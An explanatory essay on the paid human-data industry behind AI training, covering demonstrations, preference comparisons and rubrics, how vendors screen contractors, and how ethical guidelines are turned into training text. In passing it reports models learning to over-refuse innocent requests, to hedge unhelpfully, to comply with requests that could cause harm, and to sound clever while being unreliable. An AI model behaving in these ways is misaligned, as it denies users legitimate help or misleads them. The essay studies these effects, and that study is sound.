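# The ethics of paid human-data work for AI and whose values it encodes

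## How companies buy human-written text to train AI

Human-data work is paid work in which people write, compare or mark text so that an AI model can learn from it. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT first learn to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. At that stage, a model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a string of abuse about equally well, but it doesn't reliably give the answer a user needs. AI companies train it to do so using material that people produce for the purpose. Most of these people are contractors who are paid by the task or the hour and usually lack employee status. They work through a human-data vendor, a firm that recruits and manages them and sells the data or their labour to the AI company.

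Much of the material concerns competence, such as whether code runs or a diagnosis fits the scan. But contractors also decide ethical questions, such as how blunt to be with a frightened patient or what to leave out of a report, often in passing and without anyone calling these questions ethical.

### One task, from prompt to delivery

Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, Florida, logs on to the website of Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023, many afternoons after work. According to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, she belongs to a team of 40 that writes prompts asking a model to do social work tasks on fictional cases. One prompt asks for the developmental and social history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individualised education plan, the document that sets out what support an American school will give a child with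 a disability. The prompt comes with a file containing notes from interviews with the parents and the pupil, a review of school records, and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information. Kozak thinks the project involves hundreds of people, perhaps more.

On other projects, one person does most of these steps. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, is based on interviews with more than 30 workers. It follows a woman it calls Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to automation. On her first Mercor project, she and hundreds of others wrote a prompt, the chatbot's ideal response, and then a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours.

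Suppose the mother mentions in the pupil's file that she drank heavily in the year after the boy was born. The contractor reads the prompt and the file, then has to write the history that a good assistant would write. She must decide whether to include the drinking. Teachers will read the document, which the mother may not have expected, but a doctor might want to know. The contractor writes that the family had a hard first year and now has steady help from a grandmother. She then lists her criteria, including one that marks an answer down for passing on the mother's remark, so the ethical decision she made in her example also becomes a rule.

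Reviewers then check the work. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an account that Longreads (2026) excerpted, remembers typing her criteria into an Airtable, an online spreadsheet, and queueing on a round-the-clock Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. The vendor then sends a batch to the AI company. Dzieza reports that work often stops until the company has seen how the batch affects its model, and that the company may then ask for a slightly different kind of data. Katya, whose managers called the company "the client", never learned which one it was.

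Contractors invent some prompts, but others come from real users. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported in September that leaked internal documents show people reading real ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models.

### The kinds of data and what training does with them

The history the contractor wrote is a *demonstration*, a full answer that shows the model how to respond to a prompt. Workers tend to call it a "golden output". In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer adjusts the model so that, given the prompt, it becomes more likely to produce the contractor's text, word by word. After training on enough histories that leave out a parent's confidences, the model will tend to leave them out too. Some contractors also write down every step they took towards the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, and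 the model learns to imitate those steps too.

A *comparison* takes less effort because the contractor writes nothing. She reads two drafts written by the model, one that includes the drinking and one that doesn't, and marks the second as better. With many thousands of such judgements, a developer can train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, including one that nobody has read. In *preference training*, the chatbot writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards the drafts that scored higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the example, the chatbot would come to leave out the mother's remark because drafts without it scored better, even if it had never seen a history that a social worker wrote.

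The checklist is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often with weights. For the pupil's history, it might give five points for naming the source of every claim about the home, give three for language the parents can follow, and deduct eight for disclosing the drinking. A person or another model scores a draft on each criterion and adds up the points, and the total can serve as the score that training tries to increase. A rubric records the reasons for a judgment and how much each one counts, while a comparison records only which draft someone preferred.

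A model learns little from a rubric on which it already gets full marks, so AI companies often pay only for "stumpers", prompts on which the model fails. Mercor also runs what it calls world-building. Teams of lawyers, bankers or teachers role-play a workplace and produce a hundred or more documents for it, such as those of a fictional mining company considering a move into the data-centre business. A second team then tries to stump a model inside that world. Palazzolo's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI’s Business Model?* printed a request that OpenAI had sent to scores of biology PhDs. OpenAI wanted a summary of laboratory methods for measuring how variants in regulatory DNA affect gene expression, with a cut-off date of August 2024.

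### Why AI companies turned to professionals

Vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write examples and grade answers, and their work made the first ChatGPT fluent. By early 2025, according to Dzieza, people in the industry worried that this approach had reached a plateau. Training on these grades produced chatbots that were very good at sounding clever but still too unreliable to be useful.

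A model can learn to write software by trial and error without a human judge, because a computer can check whether code works. The same is largely true of mathematics. *Feeding the machine* cites OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that learned to work through problems in steps, as proof that this approach can work, but cautions that tidy, self-contained problems differ from those an engineer meets at work. No such check exists for a financial analysis, let alone a social history, so AI companies set out to build one. They needed people who could describe in detail what good work in a field looks like, which is the main reason for the rise of rubrics and the experts who write them.

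Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gives cost as another reason. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), he said that AI companies increasingly get basic preference signals more efficiently from people using their products. He said they still pay a premium for work that ordinary users can't reliably do, such as an expert spending about five hours on an evaluation framework for one professional skill. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* also describes former employees as a back door through which industry knowledge that firms keep to themselves can reach a model. Foody conceded that he may be exposing an inefficiency in the market but would not call it a loophole.

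Foody sells expert labour, so his account deserves some skepticism. The same goes for two similar claims. Mercor (2026) argues that the training needed for professional work has barely begun. Sundeep Peechu, an investor whose firm led Mercor's recent funding rounds, says people must now train models on how they actually do their work, according to Moneywise. Still, the buyers act as if they agree. OpenAI has reportedly used Juilliard music students to teach a model to compose and former investment bankers to teach a model entry-level Wall Street work (Axios, *New gig alert*, 2025).

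As models improve, demand shifts towards rarer knowledge. A linguist in Dzieza's feature went from three or four accepted rubrics a week to one at best, because by late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried. The project then closed. Experts were also available for such work. The early-career job site Handshake, which now runs its own data business, found in August 2025 that job postings had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26 percent.

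Companies still pay for the older kind of work. About 5,000 people worked on one Mercor project for Meta, tagging whatever appeared in Instagram videos.

### The market in late 2026

About half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, in contracts that can run to eight figures. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as vendors that pitch themselves as a kind of Uber for AI-training talent. Contractors often know the platform, such as Scale AI's Outlier or Surge AI's DataAnnotation, better than the vendor behind it. Handshake, Micro1 and Alignerr recruit for similar work, and LinkedIn has been testing a marketplace since the spring. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Surge supplies those three and Google, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report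 that draws on Fast Company. A contractor's idea of a good answer could therefore end up in any of several competing chatbots.

Nobody has published an audited size for the market, and the estimates count different things. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting firm's blog post, cites Time magazine's figure of roughly $1 billion a year for each major AI company and a market-research estimate of $3.77 billion for all data collection and labelling in 2024. A submission to the Online Journalism Awards gives a loose figure of $10 billion a year. Dagens PS and the Turkish outlet Bianet both put Mercor's annualised gross revenue at about $2 billion in June 2026, though they disagree about the level four months earlier ($1 billion in one, $760 million in the other). Mercor claims on its website to pay out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If both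 figures are right, nearly three-quarters of its gross revenue goes to contractors.

Headcounts come from the vendors and are even less reliable. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 graduates, and Surge says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. Foody says Mercor has over 100,000 experts in its network, but the company says only around 30,000 work on the platform in a given week. Vendors pay nothing to keep idle contractors on their books, so the size of a network is a poor guide to how many people write the data.

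Pay varies greatly. Bindley (2026), in a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint reprinted, collected several of Mercor's rates, and the job board Mozibox reposted one of its radiology listings. Futurism reported on an Ivy League PhD on food stamps who applied for a role she recalled as "philosophy intelligence analyst". The weakest source is EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, a short October 2026 item that doesn't attribute its numbers.

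| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | $180–400 | Mozibox |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | EconoTimes |
| Doctor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance expert | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed-matter specialist | up to $170 | EconoTimes |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Writing expert | $75–150 | Moneywise |
| Poet | up to $150 | Bindley |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | EconoTimes |
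| Philosophy analyst | $55 | Futurism |
| Video editor | up to $45 | Bindley |
| Video tagging for Meta | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

Almost all of these are advertised rates, many of them maximums, and they don't show how many paid hours anyone gets. Mercor says its average is $111 an hour, which is hard to reconcile with a project that paid thousands of people $21 an hour, unless the average excludes such projects. Mercor also uses data from job sites to put the average for AI trainers in general at $31, a comparison that favors Mercor.

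Evidence from outside the vendors is scarcer and suggests lower pay. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86 percent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance. The study covers data workers broadly, so it doesn't show how radiologists fare. Some workers do well. Kozak makes as much from 20 hours of training AI as from 40 hours with real families, and Dzieza met a playwright earning $10,000 a month.

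### The ethical questions

If a chatbot in a school office now leaves parents' confidences out of its reports, several people, in a sense, decided that it should: the social worker who wrote the demonstration, the reviewer who passed it, whoever wrote the guidelines (the instructions that tell contractors what counts as a good answer), and the people at the AI company who ordered social-work data. The social worker's training gives her some claim to make the decision, but the families affected never chose her, and a colleague might have included the drinking. A Mercor spokeswoman told Bindley that many experts see it as their responsibility to put their knowledge into the models, so that the results are accurate and thoughtful. I see no reason to doubt the motive, but it doesn't settle whose idea of "thoughtful" becomes the norm when two conscientious experts differ.

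Another ethical question is what companies owe the writers. Mercor's *Radiology Expert* listing offers even a specialist physician only independent-contractor status, on a project that may end early. Dzieza's interviewees describe monitoring software and sudden dismissals, and several vendors face lawsuits over how they classify their workers. These conditions raise concerns about fairness to the writers and about the text itself, since a rushed writer may give the mother's remark less thought than it needs.

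Responsibility is hard to trace along this chain. One Mercor agreement let contractors describe their work only in phrases such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Vendors and their clients have commercial reasons for such secrecy, but it means the social worker can't find out which chatbot her work helped train, and a parent who objects to the report can't discover that the social worker or her reviewer contributed to it.

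## How the writers are chosen

An AI company partly determines how its model will behave when it chooses the writers. In the earlier example of the pupil's history, some social workers would mention the mother's drinking and others would leave it out. If a vendor's entrance test happens to reject most of those who would mention it, the finished data will show near-agreement on a question that divides the profession, even if nobody told the writers to leave the drinking out.

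Screening writers matters only if the people who pass judge differently from the people who fail. They probably judge alike when checking whether code runs, but they often differ on social questions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's demographic background influenced what they rated as offensive, and their social and political attitudes influenced what they marked as sexist or misogynist.

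### OpenAI's 40 contractors

The best-documented selection of writers is the one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training an earlier model, GPT-3, on demonstrations and comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

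They wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, so they put applicants through four checks:

- Applicants flagged prompts and answers that might arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political ones. The researchers counted how often the flags matched their own.
- Applicants ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
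- Applicants wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
- Applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers aimed for at least 75 percent agreement on flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

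For legal reasons OpenAI couldn't hire by demographic group, so it used the question about cultural groups as a substitute. That question is the only one of the four checks that favours variety, and it measures confidence as much as knowledge. In the other three, the researchers' own judgement counted as the correct answer. An applicant who found a religious joke harmless when the researchers had flagged it would have lost a mark, whether she had missed something or disagreed.

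Nineteen InstructGPT contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, describes the people behind such data as overwhelmingly US-based, English-speaking crowdworkers aged 25 to 34 with master's degrees. InstructGPT's respondents also spoke English, but few were American and only 37 percent had a master's. If the model learned Californian ideas of good manners, they more likely came from the answer key than from the contractors' national backgrounds.

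The team's demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors had written almost nine in ten of those prompts, so the choice of contractors shaped the questions as well as the answers. Half of the demonstrations for contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, a token being a word or a piece of one. Only 0.3 percent of the training prompts with demonstrations were requests for a moral judgement, or about 40, one per contractor. A separate label, for sensitive content, applied to 0.9 percent. These figures are rough because the labels changed during the project, and they don't count the ethical choices in ordinary requests like the one for the pupil's history. Still, the model probably had at most one person's answer to learn from on any particular moral question.

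Ouyang and colleagues ran a partial check on whether their selection of workers had skewed the model toward unusual preferences. They hired other workers from the same vendors, without a screening test, and asked them to compare models. These workers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened team did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often. This is decent evidence that the team's idea of ordinary helpfulness wasn't unusual, but it is much weaker evidence about contested questions. GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, so people with very different values could agree that InstructGPT was better.

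### What a pass mark does to a minority view

A screen can change the mix of views a great deal without anyone intending it. Suppose a vendor gives applicants 20 items, each with an answer that the client's researchers have fixed, and passes anyone who matches at least 15. Seventy percent of applicants share the researchers' general outlook and match them 85 percent of the time. The remaining 30 percent are just as careful, but they come from a background in which people see some of these matters differently, and they match 65 percent of the time. For someone who matches on each item with probability q, independently of the other items, the chance of passing is

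P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(20 − k), summed over k = 15 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of 20. The result is 0.93 for the majority and 0.25 for the minority. Of 1,000 applicants, then, about 653 from the majority pass and 74 from the minority. The minority has gone from 30 percent of the applicants to about 10 percent of the pool. In a team of 40, that means four people instead of twelve.

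These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. With a pass mark of 14, the minority would make up 15 percent of the pool, and with 16, 6 percent. A longer test would have a larger effect. With 100 items and a pass mark of 75, the minority would shrink to about 1 percent. Test designers usually prefer longer tests because luck affects the results less, but in this example the minority got into the pool by luck.

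Some people who match only 65 percent of the time are careless, and a vendor has good reason to reject them. But the vendor can't tell from the total score whether an applicant was careless or disagreed. A reviewer could find out by asking applicants to explain the answers that didn't match, though that takes time, and vendors have many applicants.

For the dataset behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic invited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers held the site's "master" qualification, a badge for a good record. Anthropic spot-checked their writing rather than screening them on agreement, because its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. When the researchers later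 compared their own choices with the workers', the two matched only about 63 percent of the time.

Choosing workers who write well also favours people with a certain schooling, and nobody has shown that they are kinder or fairer than people who write badly. Anthropic had also tried a wider, international group of Mechanical Turk workers. It found their data considerably worse in spot-checks but did not study the difference systematically. An impression of quality therefore had a large influence on which countries' residents would define "helpful" and "harmful".

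### When a few people write most of the text

Even the size of the pool can mislead, because contractors don't all write the same amount. A more useful figure is the *effective number of writers*:

N = 1 / Σp²,

where p is each writer's share of the data. The sum Σp² is the chance that two randomly drawn pieces of text come from the same person (economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry). If 40 people write equal amounts, N is 40. Now let ten of them write 80 percent, in equal shares of 8 percent each, while the other thirty split the rest equally. The sum is 10 × 0.08² + 30 × 0.0067², or about 0.065, and N is about 15. Two randomly drawn texts are as likely to share an author as they would be in a pool of 15 equally busy people.

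Real datasets have been at least this lopsided. About 20 workers produced about 80 percent of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Even if those 20 wrote equal amounts and thousands of others shared the rest, the effective number would be only about 31. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, Kirk and colleagues report that five people gave half of the feedback, so the effective number is at most 20. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 people to provoke bad answers from its models, and around 50 of them made about 80 percent of the attempts, which gives an effective number of at most about 77.

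The busiest workers in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless project also gained influence because the researchers evaluated only the most prolific people when listing those they wanted to keep. This was a sensible use of the researchers' time, but a thoughtful person who finished three conversations a week had little chance of making the list.

Concentration apparently does no harm for some purposes. Anthropic repeated its red-teaming analysis with an allowance for the most prolific workers, and its main results held. But those results concern how easily people can make various models misbehave, not whose sense of decency a dataset reflects. The effective number overstates the variety of values in a dataset, because fifteen people who passed the same test count as fifteen even if they would give the same answer to every hard question. An overall figure can also hide the fact that a single contractor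 wrote everything about, say, end-of-life care.

A company that recorded who wrote what could calculate the number for each topic. Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching a pseudonymous identifier to every item of feedback, which would let outsiders calculate it too. Concentration is also avoidable. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries, none of whom completed more than 249 conversations.

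### Expert pools

All this detail comes from older projects, because companies have since become more secretive. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. He found limited information on how the companies select and train the people who supply preference data, especially in recent work. Academic papers also omit details about annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently reported how the researchers had recruited annotators and what expertise the annotators had, but often left out their training, language skills and social background.

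Most of the evidence on the expert pools of 2026 comes from vendors and applicants. Applicants need a credential or a professional record, and according to Bianet they then face a video interview with an AI avatar. Besides assessing their answers, the software counts their "ums", their "likes" and their words per minute, and it is supposed to gauge how logically they think from their cadence, enunciation and pacing. This is a doubtful way to measure logic, let alone tact, and it probably disadvantages anyone who speaks careful, accented or slow English. Bianet quotes an engineer on Reddit who speaks English, French and Arabic and was begging for advice on how to get through.

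Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 percent of applicants. (If the 100,000 experts in its network are the ones who got in, five to ten million people have applied, which seems like a lot.) A cutoff that strict would magnify any unfairness in the interview. Suppose people who learned English late score half a standard deviation below native speakers on average, with the same bell-shaped spread. A vendor that takes half of the native speakers will take 31 percent of the late learners, while one that takes 2 percent of the native speakers will take about 0.5 percent of the late learners. Their chances fall from roughly three-fifths of a native speaker's to a quarter. This would change the values in the pool even if no interview question mentioned ethics, because people who grew up in different languages and countries tend to differ in some of their views.

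Rejected applicants complain that selection is random, and they may be right. Random selection would be unfair to the best-qualified applicants, but it would have the advantage of preserving, on average, the mix of values among those who apply.

Selection can't correct for who applied, though. Bianet's list includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who want a second income. A surgeon with a full schedule has less reason to apply. Presumably, few people apply if they think AI companies shouldn't be building these systems at all, so the pool leans towards those who are comfortable with the project or need the money. How a company recruits also affects who applies. *LaMDA* (2022), on an early Google chatbot model, acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers and attributes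 this to how Google recruited them.

After people are hired, their availability still affects who does the writing. Victoria, a communications specialist whose real name Bianet withholds, kept refreshing her screen while other contractors claimed tasks within seconds. She had been billing twenty hours a week, but billed only three in her last two weeks before leaving. The people who remain on such a project are those who can afford to wait at a computer without pay or who need the money too much to quit. They write a larger share of the text, so assigning tasks first come, first served also lowers the effective number of writers.

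### What a medical or legal credential certifies

Vendors advertise credentials more than any other part of the selection, and a credential does give an AI company some evidence of a person's judgement. A doctor has learned what informed consent requires. A lawyer knows when she must keep a client's secret and when she may not, and most American states require her to pass a separate exam on professional conduct. Both have usually made decisions that affected real people, and could have lost their licence over a bad one. On questions that a professional code answers, the credential is good evidence that the holder knows the answer.

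Writing an ethical reply also takes knowledge of the subject. A layperson asked to write a kind reply to a frightened patient may get the medicine wrong, and a patient who believes the reply could put off treatment. It would be foolish to let people write such replies without checking that they understand the illness.

The credential is much weaker evidence on questions the code leaves open. Suppose a woman with incurable cancer asks a chatbot what her scan means. Medical ethics requires a doctor to be truthful and respect the patient's wishes, but it doesn't fix how much to say about survival before she asks. An oncologist who has seen patients gain years from a new drug might hold back, while a hospice doctor who has watched families run out of time might bring it up. Both have valid licences, but an AI company that has hired only oncologists won't hear from the hospice doctor or from patients,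 who may know better than either doctor what it's like to get that answer from a machine.

Professional training also instills habits that outsiders might not share. Lawyers learn to protect their clients' positions. If a tenant asks whether to withhold rent over a broken boiler, a lawyer will probably think first about notice periods and evidence, while a mediator might suggest talking to the landlord. A chatbot trained only on lawyers' answers could make its users a little more litigious, even if every answer is competent.

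The duty to report suspected neglect varies between jurisdictions, and so does what a family may expect a doctor to keep from them. A US licence certifies that a doctor is familiar with American rules, but a model that learns from that doctor will have users all over the world. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can be an expert on right and wrong as such. A medical licence wouldn't settle it, because medical boards don't test for moral expertise.

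### The case for a small, trained pool

The people who built small pools had good reasons, despite the drawbacks described so far. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small because they could communicate better with a few people working full-time. They trained the contractors, answered questions in a shared chat room and amended instructions that proved confusing. If one contractor asks whether a summary may mention a suspect's religion, forty people can read the answer the same day. Anthropic invited its chosen workers to a Slack channel for similar reasons. It learned there that one version of the task took longer than it had assumed, so it raised the pay.

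On Victoria's project, the workforce tripled, Slack became chaotic, and some team leaders posted "No DMs!" on their profiles. This is one person's account, but contractors on a project like that may well guess at the answers to ethical questions because nobody will discuss them. Having more writers doesn't help much if each is guessing what the client wants.

*PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, describes a recent example of careful recruitment. The team began collecting preference data in September 2024. About 40 percent of its annotators were the project's own researchers and trained specialists. An outside firm, chosen by competitive tender, supplied the others, who came from varied academic and professional backgrounds. Applicants completed a recruitment task, and those who passed were trained and had their work checked continuously. The developers attribute the high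 agreement among annotators to this process. That is plausible, though they would need to compare the annotators with an untrained group to show that training caused the agreement. A team recruited in Poland also has an obvious advantage in judging Polish answers over one recruited in California.

Defenders of small pools can also argue that the writers' own values matter little. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that although annotators' judgements put their own standpoint into a model, a project manager or client often selects which values take priority. On this view, screening applicants for agreement is no different from any employer's test of whether they can follow the house style. This argument is reasonable for items with a settled answer, such as whether a text contains a threat. It is weaker where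 the instructions don't cover a case and the contractor has to use her own judgement, since the company picked her partly because her judgement resembles its own. The InstructGPT paper describes its team of contractors as clearly unrepresentative of the people the models would affect, and doesn't claim that they were the right source of preferences.

A company could keep most of the benefits of a small pool and lose less of the variety by scoring applicants only on items where competent people from different backgrounds give the same answer. It could use the contested items to find out what range of views it has hired. In the example with 20 items, if both groups did equally well on the scored ones, the minority would still make up 30 percent of those who passed. But the company would have to find out which items are contested, and the researchers who wrote the answer key can't do that by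 consulting each other.

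## How ethical guidelines are applied to a training text

A contractor who passes the screening gets access to a project and its guidelines. No guidelines can cover every question users will ask, so people at the AI company and the vendor, and finally the contractor, have to interpret them. Part of what a model learns from the finished text comes from these interpretations rather than from the company's policy.

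### From a policy to a draft

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "My sister gets housing benefit as a single mother, but her boyfriend moved in a year ago and he has a job. Should I report her?" The documents and answers in this example are fictional.

The AI company's policy team wrote that the assistant should respect users' right to make their own decisions, should not help anyone break the law, and should consider people outside the conversation. These rules don't settle much in this case, because the sister, her children and the people who pay for the benefit are all outside the conversation. The team may have argued about cases like this one, but it left the arguments out of the policy, so the people who later apply it can't consult them. Outsiders often can't tell who took part, either, and Chalkidis found it often unclear who has the authority to set a model's objectives. In *Rule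 Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI trained models to follow a safety policy. They assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on the policy, and they treat its design as outside their scope.

Next, a project manager at the company or the vendor turns the policy into something a contractor can apply in a few minutes:

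> When a user asks about a legal or moral problem in their family, acknowledge that it is difficult. Give accurate information about the options and their likely consequences. Do not lecture, and do not help anyone hide an offence. Leave the decision to the user. Write at most 100 words.

The guideline is sensible, but it now mentions people outside the conversation only when they have committed an offence that the user mustn't hide. The manager may not have noticed this. She needed rules that a reviewer could check, and it's easier to check whether an answer lectures than whether it is fair to the sister's children.

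The manager also adds a worked example in which a user asks what to do about a colleague who pads his expenses, and the ideal answer suggests talking to the colleague before going to the boss. She chose it to show the right tone, but contractors in a hurry will copy its advice too, so "talk to the person first" becomes an unwritten rule. Nobody has considered whether that rule suits benefit fraud, where a warning gives the sister time to correct her claim but also to hide the boyfriend's things.

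A contractor asks in the project's chat room whether an answer may recommend reporting. The team lead, who has dozens of other questions to get through, replies, "Stay neutral." This fills a gap in the company's policy, but contractors who join next week won't know about it unless someone adds it to the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects their own preferences as well as the contractors', partly because they wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions in a chat room.

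### Three answers that follow the guideline

The contractor could now write any of these:

- "That's a hard position to be in. You could tell your sister what you know and suggest that she update her claim. She may have to repay some money, but coming forward herself could count in her favour. You could also report it, often anonymously. It's up to you."
- "I'm sorry, this can't be easy. If you think she's getting money she isn't entitled to, you can report it to the benefit office, often without giving your name. Staff should check the facts before they change anything, and she may have to repay what she was overpaid. Whether to report it is your choice."
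- "It's hard when your family and the rules pull in different directions. Before you decide, it may help to find out what the rules are. A welfare advice charity can explain what your sister might owe and how she could keep her home. Whether you report her after that is up to you."

Each answer is sympathetic and informative, avoids lecturing and leaves the decision to the user. None recommends reporting, so all three are also neutral in the team lead's sense. They differ in what they put first. The advice to talk to the sister gives her a private chance to put things right. The answer about the benefit office treats her the same as a stranger, which some people would call cold and others fair. The suggestion to see an advice charity puts keeping the family housed first.

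A reviewer might well prefer the advice to talk to the sister, because it resembles the worked example and gives the user something to do that evening. That choice adds a value the policy team never wrote down, which is that relatives deserve a warning before anyone tells the authorities. Plenty of people believe this, but someone who has spent years on a housing waiting list might not.

Suppose the contractor's draft had also contained the sentence "Other families are waiting for the same help," and the reviewer had deleted it for lecturing the reader. She would have applied the guideline correctly, but she would also have removed the only mention of anyone who loses out from the fraud.

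The AI company receives a prompt and an answer, perhaps with a pass mark, but not the two other answers the contractor could have written or her reason for choosing this one. This wouldn't matter much if contractors made different choices, since their preferences would partly cancel out. But if hundreds have copied the same worked example, the data will consistently favour a private warning, and the policy team may notice this only in the finished model.

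In fairness to the manager, any answer has to prioritize something, and with a longer guideline she would only have made that choice instead of the contractor.

### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

OpenAI asked contractors working on InstructGPT to consider whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. It had them put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues explain.

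OpenAI therefore trained the model on one ranking of values and tested it on another. If the user with the cheating sister went on to ask how to keep the boyfriend's name off the paperwork, a useful answer would rank higher under the training order, but declining would rank higher under the evaluation order. Putting harmlessness first in training would have required the researchers to decide when the model should refuse, and a model that learns to refuse may start to turn down innocent requests, so they left those decisions for later. As a result, the model does what the user asks in most cases, even if that could lead to harm, which the researchers described as perhaps its greatest limitation.

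The published evaluation instructions are more detailed than the fictional guideline above but still leave the benefit-fraud question open. OpenAI's definition of harm covers psychological and social harm to people, as well as harm to institutions that human wellbeing depends on. A contractor can therefore find harm in either choice, since reporting the sister hurts her and keeping quiet slightly damages the benefit system.

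For such trade-offs, OpenAI told contractors to usually rate the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They could favour the more helpful one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the question was not in a high-stakes domain such as therapy or legal advice. So the contractor has to decide whether a question about reporting one's sister is legal advice or a family problem. If two answers are about equally helpful but could do different kinds of harm, the contractor should ask which is more likely to hurt the "end user". OpenAI defined the end user as the people whom the task affects most in the real world, presumably the sister and her children, although most people would take the term to mean the person typing. OpenAI ended the instructions by telling contractors to use their best judgement.

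Contractors can understand their instructions and still have a lot left to decide. All 19 who answered a satisfaction survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, yet any two contractors on the team disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

OpenAI also revised its questions during the project. At first, contractors had to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers replaced this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. The new questions were narrower, such as whether the answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or expressed a moral judgement. Contractors can answer these more consistently, but a "yes" to the question about moral judgement doesn't record which judgement the answer expressed or whether it was a good one.

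Even a modest instruction can have side effects. OpenAI told contractors to reward epistemic humility, or admitting what one doesn't know. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many factors for anyone to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect that the instruction partly caused such hedging, though they didn't test this by training a model without it. A chatbot that hedged like this would give the worried user a list of considerations but little help.

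### Anthropic's choice to leave the words undefined

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach for its 2022 dataset. Its researchers largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers hoped that the variety of views and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking.

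There is a good argument for relying on the contractors' own judgment. The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down. Many people would know what to tell a friend who asked whether to report a relative, but would struggle to turn that advice into a rule. A guideline writer who tries may end up with "stay neutral", which is worse advice than most of the contractors would have given.

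The drawback is that nobody can look up what "harmful" means in the dataset. In the half of the project that dealt with harm, workers tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two answers. Two workers could do this task correctly and still choose different answers. One might pick the answer that explains how to report the sister, because her children could lose their home. Another might pick the answer that suggests warning her, because it could help her cover up a fraud.

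Anthropic did give workers one explicit rule, which was to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful, because lying isn't helpful. The researchers think this explains why their models became somewhat more honest. But they didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A rule like this works only to the extent that workers can and will check the answers. Testing a link takes seconds, but checking a claim that coming forward could count in the sister's favour takes much longer, because it depends on the country and the office.

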